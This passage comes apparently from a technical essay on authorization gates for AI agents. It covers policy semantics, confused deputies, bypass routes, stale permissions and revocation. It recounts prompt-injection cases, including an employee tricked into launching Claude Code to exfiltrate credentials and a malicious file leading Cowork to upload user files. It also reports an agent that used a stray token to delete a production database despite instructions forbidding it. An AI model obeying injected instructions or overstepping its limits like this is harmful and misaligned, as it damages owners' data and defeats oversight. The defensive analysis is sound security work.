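The same policy and the same error can therefore lead one enforcement point to deny access and another to grant it. Someone who reads only the policy cannot tell which will happen. A note in the standard's security advice also contradicts the standard's definition of a permit-biased enforcement point, because it states that an enforcement point must deny access without an explicit Permit.

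OASIS strongly advises against treating NotApplicable as Permit in open environments, although many web servers do so. One web address can have several spellings, for example with characters replaced by "%" codes. If a deny rule does not match one of them, the result is NotApplicable, and a server that treats this as Permit lets the visitor in.

XACML's extra answers help less than they might when facts are missing. By default, a missing attribute produces an empty collection of values and no error. It leads to Indeterminate only if the rule's author has set the MustBePresent option to true. Otherwise, a rule that denies access to anyone flagged as a credit risk doesn't apply when the flag is missing.

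### Gaining access by withholding a fact

The facts in these examples were missing by accident. Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *PTaCL*, considered what happens when a requester leaves them out on purpose. In their example, company A lets its workers read confidential files unless they also work for B, a direct competitor. Somebody who works for both sends a request with these facts:

{(employer, A), (employer, B), (confidential, true)}

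The answer is deny. If the requester can suppress the pair (employer, B), the request becomes identical to one from an ordinary worker at A, and the answer is allow. Crampton and Morisset call this an attribute-hiding attack and believe they were the first to identify it.

A requester can gain access by withholding a fact if the policy is not monotonic, meaning that an additional fact can take access away. A rule that denies access because of a reported fact has this effect, so it creates an incentive not to report the fact. If a policy contains only permit rules, and each requires certain facts to be present, a requester who withholds facts can only lose access.

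PTaCL, Crampton and Morisset's policy language, distinguishes three results when it tests an attribute: match, no match, and missing. If the attribute is missing, PTaCL evaluates the rule both as if the test had matched and as if it had not, and keeps every decision that could result. The gate then allows the request only if allow is the only possible decision. If the requester hides both employers, the rule about B might or might not apply, so the possible decisions are allow and deny, and the gate refuses the request.

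Crampton and Morisset prove that this approach works under one condition. Write ⟦t⟧(q) for the result of test t on request q, and let q′ be the same request with some facts removed. The test is monotonic if, for every such q and q′,

⟦t⟧(q′) ∈ {missing, ⟦t⟧(q)}

Hiding facts may then change a result to "missing", but it can never change a match into a non-match. If every test in policy p is monotonic, then

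⟦p⟧(q) ⊆ ⟦p⟧(q′)

where ⟦p⟧(q) is the set of possible decisions. A request with fewer facts leaves at least as many decisions open. So if allow is the only possible decision for the reduced request, it is also the only one for the full request, and the requester has gained nothing by hiding facts.

The original attack breaks the condition because the requester hides B but still reports A. The employer attribute is therefore present, and a test for B returns "no match" instead of "missing". To rule this out, Crampton and Morisset assume that whatever supplies the attributes returns either all the values of an attribute or none. They admit that this may not hold where the system's owner has little control over the supplier. They also prove a weaker result without this assumption, but it excludes policies that use standard combining methods such as deny-overrides, so most real policies still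 depend on a trustworthy source of facts.

*A framework for the extended evaluation of ABAC policies* (Morisset, Willemse and Zannone, 2019) cites several studies which found that XACML-style handling of missing information leaves policies open to attacks in which a requester hides facts. Griesmayer and Morisset built a tool that searches a policy for requests where hiding a fact gets the requester a more favorable decision. OASIS recommends avoiding, where possible, rules that depend on something not being true, and notes that people may be able to suppress their own attributes through privacy controls.

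The shop could run into this if it forbids refunds on orders under dispute and relies on the agent to report disputes. If the agent omits the dispute flag, either by mistake or because a customer has manipulated the agent, the refund is allowed. The shop could instead permit a refund only if the request includes a dispute check with the result "clear", so that an omission causes a refusal. But this gives up the main advantage of a forbid rule, because a colleague might later add a broader permit rule that allows disputed refunds. It is safer to keep the forbid rule and have the gateway look up the order's status itself, so that the agent can't control it.

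### What AuthZEN standardises

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group developed Authorization API 1.0, the standard for messages between enforcement points and decision points. *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) reports that members approved the standard in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions.

A request must name a subject (the actor), an action and a resource. It can also include a context and further properties of the subject, action and resource. The reply must contain a "decision" field that is either true or false. If it is false, the enforcement point must not allow the action. An enforcement point can send several requests in one message and have the decision point either answer them all or stop at the first denial or the first permission. If a request in the batch causes an error, its decision defaults to false.

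The standard also separates denials from communication errors. A denial is a successful reply that contains "false". The web error code 401 means that the enforcement point failed to prove its own identity to the decision point. Designers still have to decide what the enforcement point does after such an error.

AuthZEN leaves the method for combining rules open, so two compliant decision points can give opposite answers to the same request. Its decision is either true or false, with no equivalent of XACML's Indeterminate. If Cedar skips a faulty forbid rule and allows the request, the enforcement point receives the same "true" as for a request that raised no errors. The decision point may describe the error in an optional part of the reply, but the standard leaves the format of that part to each implementation. An enforcement point that has to work with any supplier's decision point therefore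 can't rely on that description. It is safer for the decision point itself to refuse the request when an error occurs.

Conditions attached to an allow decision are another weak spot. A decision point might allow a payment on condition that the enforcement point logs it. XACML requires the enforcement point to block the action if it cannot understand or carry out such a condition, while AuthZEN says only that it "MAY choose to reject the decision".

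The standard does not solve the problem of missing facts either. Many decision points store no data of their own and rely on the enforcement point to send every relevant attribute. The request's "context" field is optional, and a decision point must ignore fields it does not recognise, so if a programmer misspells "context", the request is still valid but the decision point ignores the facts inside. AuthZEN's model assumes that the decision point trusts the enforcement point to send correct values, since the enforcement point also has to carry out the decision.

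## Where the gate stands, and how actions get round it

An enforcement point can send the decision point only the facts it has, and those depend on where it stands. Suppose the shop's agent writes a script called month_end.py and asks to run it. The script reads the customer file, refunds $750 on one order and uploads a summary to an outside accountant. A gate would see different parts of this from each of five positions:

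| Position | What it sees | What it can stop | What passes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check inside the refund application | A $750 refund, with the order's history | The refund | The file read, the upload, and any refund entered directly in the database |
| A wrapper around tool calls | A request to run month_end.py | The whole script | Whatever the script does once it starts |
| A network proxy | Connections to the refund service and the accountant's site | Either connection | The file read, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
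| The operating system's sandbox | The script opening the customer file and making two connections | Any of these operations | What they mean: a $75 refund looks the same as a $750 one |
| The service that holds the refund credential | A request to refund $750 | The refund, whichever program asks for it | The file read and the upload, which don't need that credential |

A check inside the application has the best information, because the refund code already has the customer's details, the order and its past refunds. But it protects only the operations that go through that code. A coding agent may also have permission to edit the code, in which case it could change or remove the check.

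A wrapper belongs to the harness, the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls. Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare, that a wrapper can tell a read from an update and restrict individual arguments. How well this works depends on the tools. Sistla and colleagues compare two versions of a rule against uploading a file copied from a confidential one. The rule can be precise if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but if it has one general tool for shell commands, the wrapper receives a line of text and the rule can only approximate the intent. When the agent runs a script, the wrapper doesn't receive even the text of the commands inside it. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a script the agent wrote earlier that commits code when it runs, without the wrapper ever receiving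 a tool call for the commit.

A network proxy covers scripts too, if all outgoing traffic must pass through it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a proxy that allows connections only to approved domains. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy relies on the hostname the client supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Approving a domain as broad as github.com therefore leaves a way to send data out, and code in the sandbox may be able to reach a different host from the one it names. An owner who needs stricter checks can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy can then read everything the agent sends.

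Every file access and connection goes through the operating system, including those made by programs that other programs start. Claude Code's sandbox uses this to confine shell commands. By default, the commands can write only inside the working directory, but they can read almost the whole computer. The sandbox does not cover the agent's control of the desktop or its built-in file tools, which rely on the harness's permission rules.

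The operating system can observe an agent's actions thoroughly, but it has little information about what they mean. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 policies in the instruction files that 64 software projects had written for coding agents. About 29% concerned a single event that the operating system can observe, such as running a particular command, and another 16% concerned a sequence or flow of them. A further 38% required inspecting the contents of files, and 17% concerned only matters such as reasoning or style. A gate in the operating system could therefore enforce a little under half of the policies, and many of those only after someone had worked out what the instructions referred to, such as which command "run the tests" means.

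ActPlane tries to fill in the missing meaning by having the agent translate an instruction into a concrete rule, which the operating system's kernel enforces even inside scripts. For example, a rule can stop git from committing until a named test command has succeeded. The agent can't change rules that the owner loads beforehand. However, the kernel recognises a command by its program name, so a different program that does git's job would escape the commit rule. Its file writes and connections would still be visible.

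The last place a gate can stand is with the credential. *SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol that lets an agent use a secret without receiving it. The user signs a permission for one specific operation, the agent requests that operation, and a custodian that holds the secret checks the permission and carries out the operation. This arrangement doesn't help with actions that need no secret, such as deleting a local file.

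No single position covers everything, so large systems use several. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, accepts a reference monitor spread over many enforcement points, as long as together they cover every relevant action. Silverlock adds that the points should fail independently, so that a request that exploits a bug in the harness is still checked against the network's rules. In that design, the harness and the network share one source of policy, so a fault in that source can affect both.

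### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A gate in any of these positions looks up whether the requester may act. A capability is a token that names an object and carries the right to use it, so it needs no such lookup. A program must hold the token even to refer to the object, and holding it is enough to use the object. The important decision comes earlier, when somebody hands over the token. *Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, explains that ordinary operating systems contain a version of this. After a program opens a file, it receives a handle to that specific file and works through the handle.

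Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) makes the classic argument for capabilities through a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a file called STAT. To let it write there, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write any file in its home directory, which also contained BILL, the company's billing records.

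The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose BILL, the file that held the billing records. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system found the compiler's licence valid and allowed the request, and the compiler wrote the debugging output over those records.

The gate had applied its rule to the request correctly, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for its home directory, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

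Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any output file in its own directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Narrowing the licence to STAT would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

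With capabilities, the compiler would hold one token for STAT, and each user would hand over a token for the output file. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no token for it. The compiler wouldn't need to check anything, because handing over a token would both choose the file and show the user's right to use it.

Hardy concludes that capabilities must be the foundation of a system. He worked for a company that had built an operating system on that principle, but his diagnosis is still convincing. However, capabilities do not replace all of a gate's checks. A token for refunding one order does not show whether the customer's bank has since reversed the payment, so the shop would still need to check current facts. Tokens can also be stolen. An operating system can keep its tokens in protected memory, but a token for an internet service is usually a string of characters, and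 any program that reads the string can use it.

Language models make the deputy problem harder. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls them "inherently confusable" deputies because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Hardy's compiler kept its two jobs separate but had no way to express the difference. A model that holds one token for the customer file and another for email can be made to use them together, even if each token is as narrow as possible.

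Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the employee, a check on whether the agent was following its user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop this, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

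### A second path and a stray credential

Tymshare lost its billing records even though the gate checked the request. In a bypass, the check either does not happen or applies to something other than what the executor, the component that carries out the action, then does. The cause is usually one of five: an unguarded second path, a credential outside the gate, a gate and an executor that read a request differently, a marker that the requester can set, or a mode in which the gate is not enforced. Bypass may not be the most common failure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on AI agents and finds incomplete mediation in three, while in all eleven information went somewhere it should not have. These are selected case studies, so the proportions are only suggestive.

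Two of the causes combined on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations. The founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it was valid for every operation, including deletion. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

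The hosting company, Railway, confirms the main points in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). When a person deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the system waited 48 hours and let the owner undo the deletion. When a program sent the same instruction through Railway's API, as the agent did, the system deleted the volume immediately and offered no undo.

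Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to a workspace or to one project and environment, and admits that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because none of those kinds restricts which operations a token can perform. A token for the production project could presumably have deleted the project's database even if PocketOS wanted it only for domains.

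The accounts also differ on the damage, mainly because of when they were written. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane reported that PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and that Railway could not tell whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered the data, as Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* both report, so descriptions of a permanent loss are wrong.

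Railway fixed the second path by applying the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups, which had also appeared to be gone. The delay makes a deletion reversible but does not require anyone's permission, so a program with the same token could still take a database offline. Abdelwahab's only promise about the token is to look again at how customers choose its scope. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's dedicated connection for AI tools, whose fixed set of tools supposedly makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". This holds only for requests sent through that connection, and an agent that finds a powerful token on disk can bypass it.

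A stray credential can also come from an attacker. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) whose proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. An outside security researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic has since fixed the proxy so that it also requires the session's own token.

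Gaps between neighbouring tools can also give an action a second path round the gate. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports experiments on three command-line agents in which one tool enforced a boundary and the next did not. Claude Code once required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for one network diagnostic command that could also send data out.

### Two readings of one request

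A gate may approve a request under one interpretation while the executor carries it out under another. For example, a name inside an approved folder may be a link to a file elsewhere. If the gate checks only the path's text against its list, it approves the request, and the operating system then follows the link out of the folder. Anthropic's rule for Cowork is to resolve links before checking the path. A link can also change between the check and the use. To address this, Zhou and Zhang describe a system that identifies the actual object before the decision and confirms, when the operation runs, that it reaches that object.

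Tool names have the same weakness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that an add-on may replace the program behind a trusted tool. The wrapper then approves the familiar name, but the harness runs different code. The paper proposes locking tool registration so that add-ons cannot change it, and recording where each tool came from.

### A marker that the requester can set

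Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, lets developers write middleware, which is code that runs before the site produces a page. Some sites used middleware to check whether a visitor had logged in. Middleware can request pages from the same site, which could trigger the middleware again and start an endless loop. To prevent this, Next.js added an internal header, a line of information sent with the request, to mark that the middleware had already run. When the header was present, Next.js skipped the middleware.

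Visitors can set headers on their own requests, and Next.js did not check who had set this one, so a request from outside could skip the login check. Vercel, which maintains Next.js, describes the repair in its *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025). Next.js now validates the header and removes it if validation fails. Vercel told sites that could not update to filter the header out before requests reached the application.

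Rachid Allam and Yassir Alam reported the flaw on 27 February 2025. Their first report covered only old versions, so Vercel gave it low priority, and the first patches came out on 17 and 18 March. A related flaw followed, and Vercel's *CVE-2025-30218* explains that the company sped up an existing plan to remove the loop-prevention logic from middleware altogether. This is the more durable repair, because forging the marker has no effect if no component checks it.

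According to the official advisory, Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), the middleware flaw affected self-hosted sites that relied on middleware for security and did not check again later in the application. A site that also checked the login where it accessed the data still had a gate. Sites hosted by Vercel or Netlify were safe because a separate system handled the routing, though Vercel admits that this protection was incidental in its own case.

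Agents have equivalents of this header. *Ring-0 by Default* found that an agent resuming an earlier session could trust a forged record of that session. If the record contains past approvals, anyone who can edit it can add a false one.

### When the gate is not in force

Many systems suspend their checks during startup, maintenance or recovery from a fault. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this kind in Claude Code. The program asks whether the user trusts a folder before working there, but it was reading the folder's settings first. Those settings could contain commands, so opening a stranger's project could run the stranger's code before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed this by having the program wait until the user accepts before it reads project settings.

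Some exceptions are deliberate. When the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude Code may try the command again outside it. The normal permission process then replaces the sandbox as the gate, but the agent itself proposes the exception. If the owner turns this feature off, only commands on an exclusion list run outside the sandbox. Anthropic also offers a weaker sandbox mode for certain containers and advises using it only where something else provides the isolation.

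Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception, so neither a persuasive prompt nor a careless click could let a command run outside it. However, if the machine failed to start, the agent could not even help diagnose the fault. Anthropic later moved the part that handles conversation with the user outside the machine and kept code execution inside. It also moved local connector programs outside, partly because some of them need to reach other software on the computer. The virtual machine no longer restricts those connectors, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

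### Closing the gaps

The most direct remedy for stray credentials is to keep them out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for the cloud version of Claude Code that sits outside the sandbox and handles all communication with the code repository, so the repository credentials never enter the sandbox. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* recommends a similar design for other services, with a proxy that adds the key to each request after the request leaves the agent's environment. However, the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc.

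With this arrangement, the PocketOS agent would have found no token to use. But a proxy that adds its key to any request the agent sends is a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to carry out whatever the agent has chosen. The component that holds the credential also needs proof that the gate allowed each request.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes one way to provide that proof:

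1. The gate rewrites the request in a standard form, so that differences such as the order of the fields disappear.
2. It computes a hash of that form, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change.
3. It evaluates the policy and signs a decision that includes the hash.
4. The executor checks the signature and the hash, and refuses any request without a matching decision.

The gate has to sign everything that affects the outcome. Silverlock notes that DPoP, an internet standard for tying a token to its rightful holder, covers a request's method and address but not its body, so a $75 refund and a $750 refund sent to the same address could carry equally valid proof. Silverlock proposes freezing the complete request, including amount and recipient, then authorising and executing that same version. The executor has to run the authorised version, which is in a standard form, and discard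 the original because the two can differ. In Fatmi's example, an email body with a space at the end gets the same hash as one without. The space is harmless in an email, but in a file name it could identify a different file.

Payment systems have begun to use this kind of binding. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses a hash to tie a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction. The paper's own design also gives the executor a single-use credential.

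A bound decision protects only the executors that require one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies in detail how a grant should match one exact action, but states that the specification does not exclude other routes to the same effect. Whoever deploys the system must block those routes and test that they are blocked.

Fatmi's tests show what this can look like, although they ran on a prototype on a single workstation. Fatmi tried to bypass the gate by calling a tool directly, reaching it through different client software, and presenting an old decision with a new request. Each method failed in all 10,000 attempts. Fatmi also reports a coverage score of 0.9993 for normal operation. By the paper's definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid decision, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of every bypass attempt. Fatmi attributes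 the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test.

All of these attempts targeted an executor that checks for decisions. None used a forgotten password to reach the database behind it. A better test starts from the effect and works backwards through everything that can cause it. Vercel did something similar after the Next.js report, when it examined each way of hosting a site and found that only some were exposed. For a deleted database, the possible causes include the dashboard, the command-line tool, the API, every kind of token that each of them accepts, and any larger deletion that would also remove the database. The tester then tries each route without permission on a disposable copy.

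## Tying a permission to one action and keeping it current

A shop can close every bypass and still pay the same customer twice, as in the earlier example of a refund that a supervisor approved before the bank reversed the original payment. Stale authorisation of this kind arises in three main ways:

- The target changes between the check and the use, as the order did here.
- A remembered decision outlives its reasons. For example, a gate stores a yes so that it need not ask again, then applies it to a different task.
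- A revoked grant still works somewhere, because a server has an old copy or never asks whether the grant is still good.

### When the target changes between check and use

Programmers call this gap "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the classic version, which involves a program with more rights than the person running it. Suppose such a program should write to a file only if that person could have done so directly:

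1. The program asks the operating system whether the user may write to a file called "report". The user owns the file, so the answer is yes.
2. The user replaces "report" with a link to the system's password file.
3. The program opens "report" and writes to it. The operating system follows the link, and the program's own rights are enough to overwrite the passwords.

Both checks gave correct answers, but the name referred to a different file each time. The usual repair is to open the file first and then check the opened file, because a later change to the name cannot change which file is open. Another is to check and open the file in a single operation.

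AI agents make the gap much wider, because a model may take several seconds to decide how to act on what it has just read. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this in agents based on language models. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo and judged by hand that 56 had a step that relied on an earlier reading which could have gone out of date. These were opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. Their most effective defence merged risky pairs of tool calls into one, which cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned.

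Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages that changed on a schedule and on five real websites. Every agent acted on outdated information in at least one type of test. In one, agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent read it, but the price rose to $700 before the agent clicked. Agents that click at screen coordinates also clicked adverts that had moved into the button's place. Agents that select a button by its identifier often avoided the adverts, but this didn't protect them from the price change, because the button was still the right one.

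Their remedy watches the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. That shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, though it probably causes many spurious refusals on pages that change often. Some gap remains because a browser can't freeze a website, but the website could close it by accepting a maximum price with each order and checking that price as part of the sale.

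*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, listed only these two papers on the problem as of July 2026. A more recent paper, *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), found the same fault in DSH, a software gate that holds agents' actions until someone approves them. One session read a file and queued a change to it. A second session then got approval to change the same file and did so. When DSH released the first session's change, it checked the actor, the file path, the type of operation and the version of the permission, which were all in order. It did not check whether the file had changed, so the first session's change overwrote the newer work.

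This happened in the only live run that got as far as releasing such a change, so it shows that the fault can occur but not how often. Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 controlled cases with a gate that also compared the file's revision number with the one in the permission. It blocked all 160 outdated changes and applied all 140 valid ones. They argue that a time limit can't replace this check, because a short limit cancels approvals that a reviewer took time over, while a long one misses edits made before it expires. The gate also has to compare the revision and write the file as one indivisible step, or a third session can change the file in between.

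### What a permission for one action contains

The shop's supervisor could avoid most of these problems by issuing a permission that fits one refund and nothing else. It needs six fields, plus the gate's signature so that the agent can't edit them:

| Field | In the shop | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | refund-agent | Another agent gets hold of the permission and uses it |
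| Exact arguments, or their hash | Refund $750 on order 1042 to the original card | The agent obtains permission for $75 and pays $750, or pays a different card |
| Target version | Order 1042, version 7 | The bank reverses the payment after the approval, and the customer gets the money twice |
| Expiry | Monday, 6 p.m. | A permission that everyone has forgotten still works months later |
| Single-use number | 58213 | The agent presents one valid permission twice and pays two refunds |
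| Policy version | Refund policy 12 | The shop lowers its limits, but approvals under the old limits still go through |

The target version detects only changes to the record it belongs to. If the shop stores bank reversals in a separate payments table, the order stays at version 7 and the gate still pays the refund. But if a colleague adds a delivery note and the order moves to version 8, the gate refuses a valid refund. Designers therefore have to choose which changes should increase the version number. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows this choice by not requiring its version number to increase with every change to the facts behind a permission. If the numbers do not match, the enforcement point refuses the action, but the system can evaluate the request again under current conditions and issue a new permission.

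*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) versions the policy separately from the application's data. This seems sensible, because a new refund policy affects every outstanding permission, while a change to one order affects only the permissions for that order.

The single-use number works only if the gate marks it as used in the same step that releases the action. Wu and colleagues tested this on a prototype in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant. Exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. Their grants can end as consumed, expired or revoked, and none of these can be undone. The prototype kept its records in one program's memory. If a gate ran on several servers, they would all need to check the same record. Because each permission has an expiry date, the gate can delete a used number once that date has passed.

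Many grants are broader than this. If refund-agent may make any refund under $500 until the end of the month, nobody can list the exact arguments in advance, so the shop has to rely on expiry and revocation. Stored approvals have the same weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight coding agents in production use and found that these approvals can carry over into later tasks and sessions, after the situation that justified them has ended. An expiry date only partly solves this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may still be valid after its task is complete, and recommends that gates also check the state of the task and how many times the agent has used the permission.

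### How long a revoked permission keeps working

Many services accept a token after checking only its signature and expiry time. This is fast and doesn't require contact with the issuer, but the service can't detect a revocation. After a revocation, the agent can keep acting until the token expires, and sometimes longer.

The exposure window is the longest time for which actions can still take effect after the revocation:

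exposure window = remaining token lifetime + clock skew + time in a queue

Suppose the shop revokes an agent's access when its token has 15 minutes left. The service's clock is one minute slow, so it accepts the token for another 16 minutes. It checks the token when a request arrives, then queues the request for 10 minutes before carrying it out. The agent's actions can therefore continue for 15 + 1 + 10 = 26 minutes after revocation. At two actions a second, that is 26 × 60 × 2 = 3,120 actions. Of these, 1,200 were already in the queue at revocation, and the service accepted the other 1,920 afterwards.

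The shop could shorten the tokens' lifetime. It could also have the service check the agent's current token a second time, just before carrying out each action, so that time spent in the queue no longer adds to the total. The table compares these options. Its last column assumes that the agent renews each token halfway through its lifetime, so that the current token always has at least half its lifetime left if the issuer goes down.

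| Token lifetime | When the service checks | Exposure window | Actions after revocation | Issuer outage that work survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | On arrival | 26 minutes | 3,120 | 7.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | On arrival and before acting | 16 minutes | 1,920 | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | On arrival | 16 minutes | 1,920 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | On arrival and before acting | 6 minutes | 720 | 2.5 minutes |
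| 1 minute | On arrival and before acting | 2 minutes | 240 | 30 seconds |

In this example, the second check reduces exposure as much as cutting the lifetime by two thirds, without making the work more sensitive to an outage, so it is the better place to start. After that, each cut to the lifetime makes the agent depend more on the issuer. Clock error also limits how short the lifetime can be. If tokens last one minute and a service's clock runs a minute fast, the service will refuse every token as expired.

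At the extreme, the gate checks with a central authority before every action and issues no lasting tokens. This almost eliminates the exposure window, but when the authority is unreachable, the gate cannot determine whether an action is permitted.

### How Zanzibar keeps old permission lists away from new content

Google took roughly this approach with Zanzibar, the central service that decides who may see or edit items in Drive, Photos, YouTube and other products. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) explains that the service has to be highly available because the products would have to refuse their users if they couldn't reach it. At the time, the service ran on more than 10,000 servers, answered over 10 million queries a second, and had stayed above 99.999% availability for three years.

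Zanzibar keeps copies of its permission lists in more than 30 locations so that it is fast everywhere, but a copy can be several seconds out of date. This creates what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add something that Bob shouldn't see. If Zanzibar checks Bob's access against a list from before the removal, Bob can read the addition.

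Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which encodes a time. With some invented times, it works like this:

1. At 10:00:00 Alice removes Bob from the document's permission list.
2. At 10:00:05 Charlie saves the new text. Before accepting it, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar answers from the latest data and returns a zookie for 10:00:05, which the application stores together with the new text.
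3. At 10:00:07 Bob tries to open the document. The application sends Zanzibar the stored zookie along with its question. The nearest copy of the permission lists is current only to 09:59:58, so Zanzibar can't use it for this request. It reads more recent data, in which Bob no longer has access, and the application refuses.

This requires timestamps that put related changes in the right order even when different data centres record them. Zanzibar gets these from Spanner, Google's global database.

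A zookie sets a minimum for how fresh the data used in a check must be. Always using the latest data would be simpler, but each check would then need slow communication between distant regions. When a zookie is more than ten seconds old, the check can usually use a nearby copy of the data. Pang and colleagues report that such requests outnumber those with more recent zookies by about a hundred to one, so only a small share of requests is slowed by the need for fresher data.

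The zookie protects new content. If Charlie had added nothing, Bob might have been able to open the document for a few more seconds, but only to read text that Bob could already read before. This is a reasonable compromise for reading but would be a poor one for an agent that makes payments, because every payment after the revocation does new harm. Zanzibar is stricter with edits than with reads and always checks them against the latest data, which is the better model for a gate on actions.

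### Why browsers ignored failed revocation checks

The makers of web browsers faced the same problem but did not control the certificate issuers. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which ties a cryptographic key to the site's name. If someone steals the key, the site's owner can ask the issuer to revoke the certificate. Browsers used to check for revocation by querying the issuer during each connection, through a protocol called OCSP.

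Sometimes no answer came, and the browser had to reject or accept the certificate. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls rejecting it (failing closed) "hard fail" and accepting it (failing open) "soft fail". Browsers chose soft fail for practical reasons, which a Chrome engineer explained in two ImperialViolet posts, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) and *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page, which may itself need a certificate check, so hard fail could stop users from logging in. Hard fail would also have let anyone who knocked out an issuer's OCSP service take down the websites that used its certificates.

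Soft fail gave almost no protection. An attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic to exploit a stolen key, and can then normally block the OCSP request too. ImperialViolet compares the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An attacker who couldn't block the request could save a favourable OCSP response from before the revocation and present it afterwards, because responses stayed valid for several days. The checks were also slow (about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average), and they revealed to issuers which sites people were visiting.

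In 2012, Chrome planned to stop checking online whether certificates had been revoked and instead send browsers a list of revoked certificates through its update system. An attacker can still block updates, but has to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. The list had to be kept small, so it could include only a selection of important revocations.

Firefox has since removed most of that limit. Mozilla's *CRLite* lets the browser check revocations without revealing which sites a person visits. According to Mozilla, it stores all revocations on the user's device and needs about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. The change had become urgent because Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, planned to drop OCSP in May 2025, as Ristić reported in *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*. A comment in Mozilla's bug tracker warned that Firefox was accepting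 revoked Let's Encrypt certificates as a result. A browser with a local list rarely has to choose between hard and soft fail, because the revocation data is already on the device.

ImperialViolet also suggested certificates that last only days, which would make revocation largely unnecessary. This works like a short token lifetime and depends on the issuer in the same way. In 2025 a certificate could still last up to 398 days.

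Designers of agent gates can adopt pushed revocation lists. If the issuer sends each new list to every enforcement point, a revoked token works only until the next list arrives, however long tokens normally last. The gate should refuse to act when its list is too old. The agent must also be unable to block updates, a condition that is easy to overlook when the agent and the gate run on the same computer.

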